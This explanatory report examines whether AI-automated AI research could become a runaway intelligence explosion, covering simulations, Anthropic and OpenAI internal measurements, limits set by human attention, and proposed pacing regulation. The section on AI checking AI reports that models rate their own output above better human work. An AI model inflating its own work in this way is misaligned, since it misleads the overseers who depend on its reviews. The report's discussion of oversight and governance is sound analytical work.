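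An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to grow fast enough. In 200,000 simulated combinations of the uncertain inputs, both did so in 49%, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The paper presents the 49% as the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not as a probability. The simulations leave out the chips needed for experiments and training. Including this bottleneck, which Whitfill and Wu studied, would lower the figure. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

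The weakest assumption is that a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length. Deciding which experiment is worth running may take a good researcher ten minutes, but AI developers say their models do worst at this kind of task.

AI speeds up some parts of AI development much more than others, and the parts it barely helps soon limit the total gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts temporary "growth spurts", with the biggest gains in work that a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network. An acceleration could also be narrow, improving the abilities that help with AI research and mathematics while others lag. An AI that improved this way would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence until the gains spread to its other abilities.

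### What laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed account from inside a company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

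People judge their own speed poorly, so tests are better evidence. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make a training program for a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing its checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. One would expect AI to do best on tests like this, with a fixed goal and automatic scoring, and the effect on real training can be much smaller. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found improvements in 2025 that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%.

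Claude has also done a whole research project. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

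Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because the researcher's choice could have been improved in every case, 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the staff. The rise between the two models, released a few months apart, is more informative than the scores themselves.

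In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and at AL5 on none of it. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that there is no standard method for measuring this and that AI systems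 may end up rating AI-generated work.

Even if the 26% of the work that Claude leads needed no people, the formula for the human limit implies that research would go at most 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast, with σ between 0 and 0.61. Claude also helps with most of the other work, so the real gain could be larger, but leading a quarter of the work is far from enough to produce a runaway.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve.

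The obvious remedy is for AI to check AI. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Checking research is harder. In Hong's November 2026 test for Epoch AI, no model met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas in research, settle for their first attempt and rate their own output above better human work, and this last habit makes them poor replacements for human reviewers. The tasks involved analysis and writing, not training models, so the test is weaker evidence about the engineering half of AI research.

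OpenAI has published less. When it released GPT-5.6 in July, it said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern needs supervision, so this fits Anthropic's description of AI that carries out research tasks well but does not yet decide the direction of the research.

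### Is the loop closed yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses such reports for a rough test of whether the loop can sustain itself. On Epoch AI's capability index, each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those points have to double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, which requires about 15% more research effort per point. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. If AI made researchers four times as productive over the same period, as the poll suggests, the gain was about 9% per point, too little for the loop to sustain itself.

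The poll probably overstates the gains. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But the 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. With the language model estimate of 1.89, the threshold drops to about 8%, which the generous reading of the poll would already exceed. The gain per point has also been rising, since early models gave researchers almost no help.

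Forecasts vary more than the evidence does. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January, in the essay excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, that this point was perhaps one to two years away. Both work for a company that sells the technology but also has reasons to avoid alarming regulators. In a METR study of August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. If the trend is 10x a year, tripling the pace would mean growth of 1,000x a year, which adds two extra years of progress every year.

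Clark's forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion. Even if an AI trained its successor unaided, new ideas would still get harder to find and the stock of chips would still be fixed. If r is below 1, each successor would take longer to arrive than the last.

Proposals for regulation now address this route. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The rule makes sense only if AI-driven research could make progress run away. In the example with r at 1.5, each doubling from the fifth onwards takes less than 90 days. If each model generation brought one doubling, a 90-day wait would allow at most four doublings a year, or 16x, not far above Epoch AI's best guess of 10x for software progress today. But the wait doesn't limit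 the size of each generation, so a laboratory could save up several improvements and release them in one much larger step.
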